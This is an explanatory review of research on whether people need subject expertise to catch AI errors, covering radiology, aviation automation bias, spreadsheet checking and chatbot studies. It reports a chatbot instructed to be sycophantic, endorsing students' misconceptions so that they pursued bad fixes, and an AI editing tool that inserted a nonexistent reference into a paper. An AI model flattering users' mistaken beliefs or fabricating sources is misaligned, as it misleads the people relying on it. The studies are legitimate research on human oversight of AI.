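# Domain expertise as a precondition for catching AI errors

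## What it takes to catch an AI error

The large language models behind AI chatbots sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. Companies that run these chatbots tell users to check the answers, which assumes that a person who checks will notice the mistakes. Researchers in medicine, software security and human–computer interaction have tested whether this is true of people who do not know the subject.

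Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to preserve green beans in jars. The answer is to wash the jars, pack the beans, cover them with salted water and boil the sealed jars for three hours. He reads it twice, checks that the quantities add up and the steps don't contradict each other, and finds nothing wrong. But following these instructions could poison him. The spores of the bacterium that causes botulism survive boiling water, and beans are not acidic enough to stop them growing, so the jars need a pressure canner, which heats them well above 100 °C. A food scientist would have caught the error at the word "boil", which the man read twice without seeing a problem.

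### Four steps

To catch an AI error, a user has to look in the right place, recognise the flaw, decide to reject the answer, and supply something better. Looking mostly takes checking effort, which includes the time a user puts into rereading the answer, running tests and opening sources. Recognising the flaw takes knowledge, which a third reading of the same text will not provide. Rejecting the answer takes confidence in one's own doubt. Supplying a better one takes knowledge again, often more of it, since a person can suspect that an instruction to boil something is unsafe without knowing what temperature is safe. This division is a little rough, because knowledge also tells people where to look, and people can gain knowledge by putting effort into reading a good outside source.

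Long before chatbots, a classic study of radiologists showed that people can look at something without recognising it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists' eyes went as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the eyes never landed on the nodule. In about 25%, they landed near it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine classed as a failure to pick the nodule out from its background. In the remaining 45%, the eyes stayed longer, and the radiologist presumably saw the spot but misjudged what it was. The last two groups both count as failures of recognition in the sense used here. The 600-millisecond cutoff is shaky because, as *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out, different abnormalities need different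 viewing times. But moving the cutoff would not change the main result, that radiologists had looked at or near about 70% of the nodules they missed.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, separately scored several of the steps in catching an error. They gave faulty worked solutions to 16 students at a selective Shanghai high school, eight of them very strong in mathematics and eight average. One solution "proved" that 5 is greater than 16, so all the students knew it contained an error. All eight strong students and two of the average students found the faulty step, which multiplies two inequalities even though one contains negative numbers. On another problem, five average students located the error, but only three could write a correct solution. The time taken did not differ significantly between the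 two groups, so there is no sign that the average students failed by hurrying, but this is weak evidence because a sample of 16 would reveal only a large difference.

People can also fail to reject an answer they doubt. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe an experiment in which 77 people worked with a language model whose answers contained injected misinformation. Accepting false information despite hesitating over it was one habit that distinguished the participants who relied on the model most. Blanchard and colleagues want researchers to record skepticism, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance separately, but few do. Of the 18 studies in their table, two examined skepticism and six examined verification, while reliance was the standard outcome. When a participant in such a study accepts a wrong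 answer, researchers usually cannot tell from the data which step failed.

### What counts as expertise

Domain expertise here means knowledge and practised skill in the subject of the AI's answer. A novice, or layperson, has little or no training in that subject, even if they are skilled in others. In studies, "expertise" often refers to a measure of something else.

General education, even combined with teaching experience, is a poor substitute for subject knowledge when catching errors. For *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recruited 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience to rate teaching videos. One video, on meiosis, a type of cell division, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the subject knowledge to judge it. The AI system under study flagged the mistake.

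Medical researchers often count years of experience, which are easy to record. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) also measured skill directly. They asked 140 radiologists about their years of experience, specialisation in the chest and past use of AI tools, and measured each one's error when reading chest X-rays without AI. They measured this error on different cases from the ones they used to estimate the effect of AI, so that a good radiologist who had an unlucky batch would not seem to gain from AI merely by returning to their usual accuracy. None of the four measures reliably predicted how much AI help improved or worsened a radiologist's accuracy. Because this result combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, it does not show whether any of the measures predicts how well radiologists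 catch AI errors.

Self-rated expertise is even easier to collect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people taking AI advice and found that 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and that researchers mostly measured expertise through self-reports. Self-ratings can measure something quite different from skill. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) asked 455 people to make personal finance decisions with AI advice and labelled the top 30% on a three-item scale "experts", while noting that the label implied no credentials. The advice was always sound. When the AI advised on every decision, the self-rated experts switched to its recommendation 38% of the time, and everyone else 73%. Some of those refusals did no harm, because each problem had two good options and the participant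 might already have chosen the other one. Even so, the scale seems to measure willingness to reject advice at least as much as ability to spot a mistake. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) checked self-assessment by asking people how many questions they had got right and subtracting the true number, so that a positive difference meant overconfidence.

Writing style is no better a guide to a user's expertise. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of test-taking with an AI assistant, novices wrote longer queries with more jargon than experts did, often because they copied the exam question. A system that estimated expertise from the query could have misclassified these novices as experts.

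Knowing how AI models fail is different from knowing the subject they are answering questions about. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) gives an example in which a practising scientist noticed that a model's answer had some equipment tests in the wrong order. The model's developer, who presumably knew far more about language models, missed the error. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they learned through use which findings their AI tool tended to get wrong, and rechecked those. The two kinds of skill do not always go together. Among the quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. Some strong teams rejected good advice, and some weak teams accepted bad advice.

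Learning an AI's weaknesses also depends on finding out when it was wrong, so users who cannot recognise its errors have little to learn from unless someone points them out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science and logic questions with assistants that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When people were shown the true answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. When they were not shown it, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

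### Scoring a user who checks

An override is any rejection or change of the AI's answer. A correct override replaces a wrong answer with a right one. A false alarm is the rejection of a right answer.

For example, a user might review 100 AI answers, 10 of which are wrong, and reject 12. Four of the rejected answers are wrong, and the user corrects three of them. The other eight are right, and the user replaces them with wrong answers.

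| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Wrong answers repaired (correct overrides) | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 8 of 90 | 8.9% |
| Final answers that are right | 82 + 3 of 100 | 85% |

The AI alone would have scored 90 out of 100. The user corrected three of its errors but changed eight of its right answers to wrong ones. The false-alarm rate was under 9%, but false alarms still outnumbered corrections because the AI had given 90 right answers and made only 10 errors. Overriding the AI raises the score only when the user corrects more answers than they spoil.

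A user's rejection rate is a poor guide to their final accuracy. With the same 12 rejections, this user could have ended with anywhere from 78 right answers, if all 12 rejected answers had been right, to 98, if they had found and repaired all 10 errors and spoiled only two right answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with a weaker AI. If the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

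People working with AI often do worse than the AI alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, that counted a case as solved if the right diagnosis was among the three a clinician listed. Clinicians without AI solved 37.2% of cases, clinicians with AI 57.5%, and the AI alone 77.1%. Of the 178 responses that began wrong when the AI was right, clinicians corrected just 85. This is under-reliance, the rejection of a right answer that would have helped. Accepting the AI's errors explained hardly any of the shortfall,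 since only one of 69 initially right responses turned wrong after a wrong suggestion.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 studies score it from the final decision alone, which gives credit to users who merely happened to agree with the AI. Another 10 use a finer method that records the user's own answer first. Researchers then measure how often users who began wrong switched to right advice (85 of 178 in the kidney trial) and how often users who began right kept their answer despite wrong advice. The other two studies score whether the AI's influence did good or harm.

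Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that these counts run together two different faults. They define the reliance level as

γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H),

the probability that a person's final action *a* matches the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own. A user can follow the AI too often or too seldom, which produces what they call reliance loss. A user can also follow it at the right rate but on the wrong cases, which produces discrimination loss. For a user able to repair any answer, a rough version of the split works on the 100 answers above. A perfect checker scores 100, and the best possible score with 12 rejections is 98. So two of the 15 lost points come from rejecting too much, and 13 from rejecting the wrong answers or repairing them badly. A general warning that AI makes mistakes can shift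 γ. Domain expertise, if it helps, should show up mainly in discrimination.

Over-reliance in this sense can be reasonable. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the AI was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the user could expect the AI to do better than they would. If someone is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, it is reasonable for them to accept its answers, including the rare wrong one. The rates in the table are outcome-graded. Automation bias is a narrower term for the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

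### Planted errors

Researchers can compute these rates only if they know which answers are wrong, so the main method in the field is to plant errors. They take AI answers, or write some in the style of an AI, then put known mistakes into a few and leave the rest correct. They don't tell participants which answers are wrong, and they count how many wrong answers and how many correct ones each participant rejects.

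*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that has the usual design. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Comparing each reader's accuracy with right and wrong suggestions gives a clean estimate of how much bad advice sways readers. However, this was a simulation with a 30% error rate in the last 40 cases, and readers may behave differently with a tool that errs once a month.

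Counting false alarms matters as much as counting catches, since a checker who rejects everything catches every error. Dong and colleagues falsified some of the AI scores that their 12 raters saw, and the raters disagreed with 44% of the false scores and 10% of the correct ones. Larger falsifications were easier to catch, with raters catching 29% of the scores that were off by two points on the five-point scale and 55% of those off by four. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had AI reviewers look for them. The best reviewer caught 71, but Litvak did not measure false alarms.

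The results also depend on which errors a study uses. The seven errors that none of Litvak's systems caught were all omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. A study that plants only false statements would miss this kind of failure. Dong and colleagues discarded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means their 44% cannot show whether subject knowledge helps. The meiosis mistake, which nobody planted, comes closer to showing this.

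Moderation, where one factor changes how strongly another affects an outcome, is the hardest thing to establish with this method. Expertise moderates the effect of checking effort if ten more minutes of checking add more correct overrides for an expert than for a novice. To test this, researchers need planted errors, a sound measure of expertise and a record of effort in the same experiment.

There are three views on how much catching an AI error depends on knowing the subject. The first is that checking fails without domain knowledge, because a novice can look at a flaw and not see it. The second is that experts miss AI errors too, so knowledge is at best partial protection. The third is that tools and outside sources can substitute for expertise, and that the man with the beans only needed to check a reliable canning guide.

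## The view that checking fails without domain knowledge

The first of these views rests on the fact that people notice mistakes when something differs from what they expected. The man with the beans did not know enough about canning to expect a pressure canner.

### An expectation to compare with

A woman in the United States who is planning her first bakery asks a chatbot for a profit forecast. The forecast lists a year's sales, ingredients, rent and $200,000 in wages, and shows a profit of $12,000. She checks that the columns add up and that the rent matches the lease. An accountant reading the same page also knows a bakery's usual costs, including the payroll tax that employers pay on top of wages, usually 7.65%. He looks for that tax, finds it missing, and calculates that the $15,300 owed would turn the profit into a $3,300 loss.

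Both readers compared the forecast with what they expected. The novice's expectations were general, but they would have let her catch a wrong sum or a contradiction. The view therefore implies that novices can catch some errors but miss those that leave the text tidy and consistent. Rereading doesn't help them much with these, because they make the same comparisons again.

Omissions are the hardest errors for a novice to catch. A suspicious reader might look up a false statement, but a missing line gives a novice nothing to be suspicious of. The software engineer ssikira, in *You can't evaluate what you don't understand*, argues that the hardest bugs are missing code, such as an absent defence against attackers who type database commands into a web form. The app still runs, so a user who has never heard of this attack has no reason to ask about it. The psychologist David Dunning, in his chapter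 *Dunning Kruger Effect*, counts such gaps among the "unknown unknowns". If the baker had known that payroll tax existed, she could have looked up the rate.

Readers without subject knowledge judge an answer by other signals. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, suggests that a fluent summary seems reliable because it reads well, and a ranking seems objective because software produced it. ssikira adds that when a novice thinks an answer looks good, it means only that nothing raised a doubt, and fluent text raises few doubts whether it is right or wrong. Both pieces are essays, and neither author measured how often this happens.

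Chatbots also explain their answers, but a novice with no opinion on the matter uses the explanation to form one, and then judges the answer by a standard that came from the same chatbot. An expert can use the explanation to test an opinion they already hold. If the chatbot had explained that the bakery's staff costs consist only of wages, the accountant would have found the error sooner, while the baker would have come to believe something false.

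### Judging takes the same skill as doing

Kruger and Dunning (1999) made a general version of this argument in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. They argued that the knowledge people need to write a grammatical sentence also lets them recognise one, whoever wrote it. In their best-known result, on self-assessment, students in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored at the 12th percentile on average but guessed that they were at the 62nd.

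In a less famous part of the paper, the task is closer to checking an AI's answer. After 84 Cornell students had taken a 20-question grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited back the 17 lowest scorers and the 19 highest, and asked them to grade five other students' tests. The top group's grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom group. The bottom group misjudged each test by about 3.5 questions, and the top group by about 1.8. The weaker students were clearly worse judges, but their correlation was well above zero, so they could still tell good tests from bad ones to some extent.

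Critics have argued that the self-assessment result is partly a statistical artefact. People's guesses about their scores are only loosely related to their actual scores, so the lowest scorers' guesses will on average be less extreme than their results. Someone near the bottom also has little room to guess too low. If most people also think they are a bit better than average, a large gap between guess and score can appear at the bottom even when everyone judges their own answers equally well. Kruger and Dunning accepted that this effect was inevitable but doubted that it explained the whole pattern, because the bottom group misjudged itself by much more than the top group did.

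Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, found a way to test the two explanations against each other. Let *p* be the chance that a person answers a question correctly, and ε the chance that they misjudge whether they did. The chance that they believe they were right is then

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Belief tracks the truth exactly when ε is 0 and has no connection with it when ε is 0.5. Jansen and colleagues first ran a simulation with ε set to 0 for everyone. Low scorers still overestimated themselves, because the simulated people started with a prior belief about their ability and a short test moved that belief only part of the way towards the evidence. In a second version of the model, ε was larger for people with lower scores. The researchers then repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 participants in each,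 and the second version explained the results better.

The objection therefore weakens the famous gap as evidence, but it doesn't affect the claim that matters for checking, that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The objection is also weaker against the grading experiment, because regression to the mean would shrink a difference between the two groups, not create one. However, that experiment had only 36 participants.

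Kruger and Dunning also tried to improve people's skill directly. They gave 140 students a logic test, then trained a random half of them in that kind of problem for about ten minutes before everyone reviewed their own answers. The training helped students recognise how limited their ability had been. Because they assigned the training at random, general intelligence cannot explain the difference. The result is also more hopeful than the view might suggest, since ten minutes of teaching can supply some of the missing knowledge when the task is narrow enough.

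### Errors in spreadsheets

Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993), in *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, tested how well people find errors in finished work that someone else has produced, which is closer to checking an AI's output. They planted up to two errors in each of six small spreadsheets and gave the spreadsheets to 30 certified public accountants and 30 business students. Some errors were accounting mistakes and others were mistakes in the spreadsheet formulas.

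The accountants found more of the accounting errors than the students did, as the expectation mechanism predicts. People experienced with spreadsheets worked faster than beginners but were no better at finding the formula errors. People with both kinds of expertise found the most errors in the shortest time. Since knowledge of the tool mostly saved time, skill with chatbots may not make up for not knowing the subject.

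However, participants found only about 55% of the errors on average, even though the errors were simple and easy to notice. Half the participants were professional accountants, so domain knowledge was evidently not enough to make checking reliable.

In a follow-up experiment, Galletta and co-workers found that people who could see the formulas caught no more errors than people who saw only the final numbers. This fits the idea that having more material to inspect helps little by itself. But people who worked from printed spreadsheets found more errors than people who worked on a screen, and took longer. Both groups presumably knew about the same amount of accounting, so the screen readers must have missed some errors they could have recognised.

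### Judging the source instead of the answer

A novice who cannot judge an answer might still be able to judge where it came from. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. A fellow expert can compare what each of them says with their own opinions on the subject, but a novice has no opinions on it that they trust. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice therefore has to rely on indirect evidence about the experts themselves, and Goldman discusses five kinds:

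- how well each expert argues and answers the other's objections;
- whether other experts agree;
- how people who assess experts rate them, including through formal credentials;
- whether either expert has an interest or bias in the matter;
- how often each has been right before.

Some of these cues are weak when the source is a chatbot. Goldman himself warns that quick, smooth replies can come from coaching, and a chatbot's replies are quick and smooth whether or not they are right. Agreement is informative only if the second source is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. In Goldman's notation, where X(H) means that X believes a hypothesis H, the second source Y adds evidence only if

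P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) > P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H).

A disciple who repeats whatever a guru believes fails this condition, however reliable the guru is. A second chatbot trained on much the same text as the first may also come close to failing it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to assess a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked. The baker and the man with the beans, though, would get this evidence only after relying on the wrong answer, through a tax bill or a case of botulism. It might make them warier of the next answer, but it would arrive too late for them to catch this error.

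Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that using these cues well takes expertise too. A consensus is good evidence only if the experts reached it independently enough, and how far they should rely on one another differs from field to field. Skilled debaters can also seem more convincing than real experts to an audience that doesn't know the subject. Levy thinks people can use the cues to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but this helps only if the sources they already trust are good.

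ssikira takes seriously one way around this, which is that people might trust AI as they trust a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions. They reasonably trust a compiler without understanding how it works because it has a long record of working. ssikira answers that only someone with legal expertise could establish that an AI reliably writes sound contracts. This is true, but that person doesn't have to be the user. A few lawyers could test the system and publish its error rate for everybody.

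Novices could learn from a published error rate how much to rely on the AI, but not which of its answers to reject. Goldman's cues, when they concern the source as a whole, can likewise make a novice's trust more reasonable without helping the novice catch a particular mistake.

### When the aid leads its user

The theory of technology dominance predicts what happens when people work with a system that contains more expertise than they have. The accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed it in 1998, partly to explain why the big professional firms had largely given up on expert systems, programs meant to make specialists' knowledge available to other staff. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates and extends the theory's eight propositions.

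Four of the propositions concern when people rely on a decision aid. Among users with low to moderate experience, those with less experience rely on it more. People also rely on it more when the task is more complex. When experienced users face a complex task, they rely on the aid more if they are familiar with it and if it works through the problem as they would.

Two more propositions predict that relying on the aid improves decisions when its expertise matches the user's, and that when it doesn't match, less expert users run a greater risk of a poor decision. Arnold and Sutton reason that novices may wrongly collect or interpret the information that goes into the system, and don't know enough to consider whether its output is reasonable. The remaining propositions predict that, in the long run, people who keep using an aid lose their own skills and a profession that depends on such aids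 advances more slowly.

Sutton and colleagues cite support from several professions. In a study of insolvency specialists, advice from an intelligent system made novices' decisions more biased, while experts used it to reduce their existing biases. In another study, Seow asked people to assess a company's internal controls, its safeguards against error and fraud. Some used software that took them through a fixed list of controls, and others used software that let them write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Those with the fixed list missed more of the weaknesses that it didn't cover.

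Seow's result shows how an aid can replace the user's own idea of what should be there. But it also counts a little against the view, because novices who had to explore on their own did better. They evidently knew enough to recognise some of the weaknesses, while the list had stopped the novices who were given it from looking.

Experts do not always test an aid's reasoning either. Sutton and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and co-workers in which experts relied on a decision aid much less than novices did. But the experts showed no sign of looking up the available information about how the aid worked. They may just have compared its conclusion with their own. That would be enough to make them resist bad advice, but also good advice whenever their own conclusion was wrong.

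Most of this research predates chatbots, and the people who reviewed it include the theory's two originators. The reviewers also note that most studies of the theory used experienced workers who would not generally count as experts. The evidence therefore shows that novices are easily led more clearly than it shows how much expertise a person needs to avoid being led.

### A chatbot that agrees with novices

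A novice may also have a wrong expectation, and a chatbot's answer can match it. Language models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are mistaken. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects people learning machine learning.

The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of the subject but were not experts. They averaged about three out of five on a screening quiz. Each tried to improve two faulty programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. Bo and colleagues had planted four conceptual errors in each program, such as training data with ten times as many examples of one class as of the other. Participants first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work on the program with a chatbot.

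They used a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the user's misconceptions, inferred by another model that had access to the solutions. Bo and colleagues instructed one chatbot to go along with the user's beliefs. The other had no such instruction and tended to correct the misconceptions.

Participants achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, when they used the less sycophantic chatbot. With the sycophantic one they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely between people, but everyone used both chatbots, so differences in ability cannot explain the gap.

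The students asked questions based on misconceptions, and followed the advice they got, about equally often with the two chatbots. But they spent 47% of their working time over-relying on the sycophantic chatbot, mostly by pursuing bad ideas it had endorsed, compared with 3% for the other. They also rated the two as about equally helpful and reliable. Twelve students noticed no difference, and another five noticed only differences in things such as formatting or depth of explanation.

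Effort did not help these students. One asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem the program didn't have, received irrelevant code, and spent several exchanges trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. All the participants could see scores showing how well their program performed, which gave them some evidence that a fix had failed but didn't show which of their beliefs was wrong.

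Wrong expectations also led to the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Another student was sure that the income program could not be overfitting (fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on new data) because it used only six features. The student ignored the less sycophantic chatbot's correct warning that it was overfitting, and later marked the chatbot down for reliability.

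The experiment is good evidence that novices can follow bad advice without noticing, but weaker evidence that expertise would have prevented this, because it included no experts. Students who knew more about machine learning were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, although 24 students from similar courses may differ too little for such an effect to show. The sycophantic chatbot was also an extreme case, because it was instructed to support the user's beliefs and participants had to state their beliefs before they began.

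### What the view predicts

The view makes a prediction about checking effort. Since catching an error takes both looking and recognition, the chance of catching it is roughly

P(catch) = L × R,

where L is the chance of looking in the right place and R is the chance of recognising the flaw after looking. For an omission, looking in the right place means considering whether the missing item should be there. Effort mainly raises L, and subject knowledge mainly raises R.

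If extra checking raises L from 50% to 90% for everyone, an expert who recognises 80% of the flaws they look at will go from catching 40% of errors to catching 72%, while a novice who recognises 10% will go from 5% to 9%. Not every catch becomes a correct override. If the expert can supply the right answer nine times in ten and the novice one time in two, the extra checking produces about 29 more correct overrides per 100 wrong answers for the expert and two for the novice.

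These numbers are invented, and the novice's 10% may be too low for many tasks, since two of the eight average students in the Shanghai study found the faulty step in a proof. The calculation also assumes that effort leaves R unchanged, which is plausible if the novice only rereads the answer but not if they consult a good textbook. Extra scrutiny may also make novices more suspicious of right answers as well as wrong ones, which would add false alarms. If the view is correct, telling novices to check more carefully should barely raise their correct overrides and could leave them with fewer right answers than if they had accepted everything.

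## The view that experts miss AI errors too

Maxim Topaz, who leads a team at Columbia University that develops AI for health care, routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers. A few weeks after he submitted one, the journal asked him about a reference (Fortune, 2026). The AI tool had inserted a source that did not exist. Topaz knew his subject and knew that language models invent references. He would probably have recognised the fake if he had checked the references, but he had only wanted help with the wording and had little reason to look there.

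In the terms of the last section, Topaz had a high R, the chance of recognising a flaw, and a very low L, the chance of looking in the right place. People who hold the second view think that professionals miss most errors for reasons like this. They also point to the step after recognition, when a person has to decide whether to act on a doubt. With that step included, the chance of rejecting a wrong answer is roughly

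P(reject) = L × R × D,

where D is the chance that someone who has recognised a flaw goes on to reject the answer. Attention and incentives mostly affect L, and deference to the machine lowers D. An expert who looks in the right place 10% of the time, recognises 80% of the flaws there and always acts on them will reject 8% of wrong answers, slightly fewer than the 9% that the diligent novice in the last section caught.

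### Pilots who knew better

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. They had to follow a target with a joystick, watch four gauges and track their position on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

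The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Blind trust in the aid doesn't explain this well, because they guessed that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Overall, the aid helped more than it hurt, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with about 84 for the others.

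Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake as the novice students in a simulator. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights on which the cockpit's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. They had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

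In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly automated aircraft in scenarios of this kind. They found that pilots describing their decisions were liable to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been there. Expertise may even have contributed to the error, since a person has to know which cues usually accompany an engine fire to imagine having seen them.

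Mosier and colleagues also tried making some of the pilots more accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

### A wrong grade under two labels

It is hard to tell whether the pilots failed to look at the other indicators or looked and deferred to the alert. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment that made looking so easy that deference was the more likely explanation for a missed error. In the experiment, 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece, with 20 years' experience on average, reviewed a student's exercise in their own subject. The exercise came with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the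 student's five answers as correct or incorrect. A randomly assigned label attributed the grade to either a colleague or an AI system.

The grade was always a 5, which was wrong by three points. In the harsh condition the student had four answers right and deserved an 8, and in the lenient condition the student had one right and deserved a 2. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. Goulas and colleagues measured how far that grade was from the fair one, so a teacher who kept the 5 would have a gap of 3.

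| Condition | Fair grade | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 22% after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. The raw averages differed by about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

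The researchers think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says people don't give a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt. In the harsh condition, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect. However, teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying that choice. Even in the harsh condition, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague on average, which fits poorly with the idea that they deferred to it because they thought it more able.

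Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. They could not detect an effect on teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree, taught science or were less confident. They warn that some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, better-qualified teachers showed no sign of resisting the AI more, and years of teaching made no difference.

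The list of marked answers is the design feature that best supports the second view. Anyone who could count four correct answers out of five could work out the fair grade, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why teachers left the grade too low. But the task required hardly any subject expertise, so the experiment reveals little about it. The teachers also had little at stake. The typical teacher finished in about seven minutes, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

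The effect of the AI label is also small compared with the gap without it. Teachers who believed a colleague had graded the work were still 1.4 or 1.9 points from the fair grade on average. Because every teacher saw a suggested grade, the results don't show how much of this gap came from the influence of the suggested 5 and how much from ordinary disagreement about marking. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made people less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. Deference to suggestions in general may be a bigger problem than deference to AI.

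### The best readers and the hardest cancers

*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) suggests that a computer's help may harm the performance of the most skilled people the most. The paper re-analysed an experiment in which 50 professionals, mostly radiologists, read the same 180 mammograms twice, once unaided and once with software that marked suspicious areas. Sixty of the mammograms showed cancer. The original researchers had found no significant effect of the software on average, and no evidence that it affected more and less able readers differently.

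Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the average concealed gains and losses that cancelled out. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it unaided, and scored each reader's skill as

skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader sent for further tests, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader did not. Someone who guesses scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then modelled the chance that a reader of a given skill would catch a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without the software, and took the difference.

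With the software, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7). These six had caught about 40% of the difficult cancers unaided, so their rate fell to roughly 26%, slightly below the other readers' unaided rate of 29%.

The software had correctly marked only four of the 15 difficult cancers. When Povyakalo and colleagues analysed the correctly marked cancers separately from the rest, the skilled readers showed no significant loss in either set. This does not clearly support the idea that skilled readers may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance and stopped searching when they would normally have continued.

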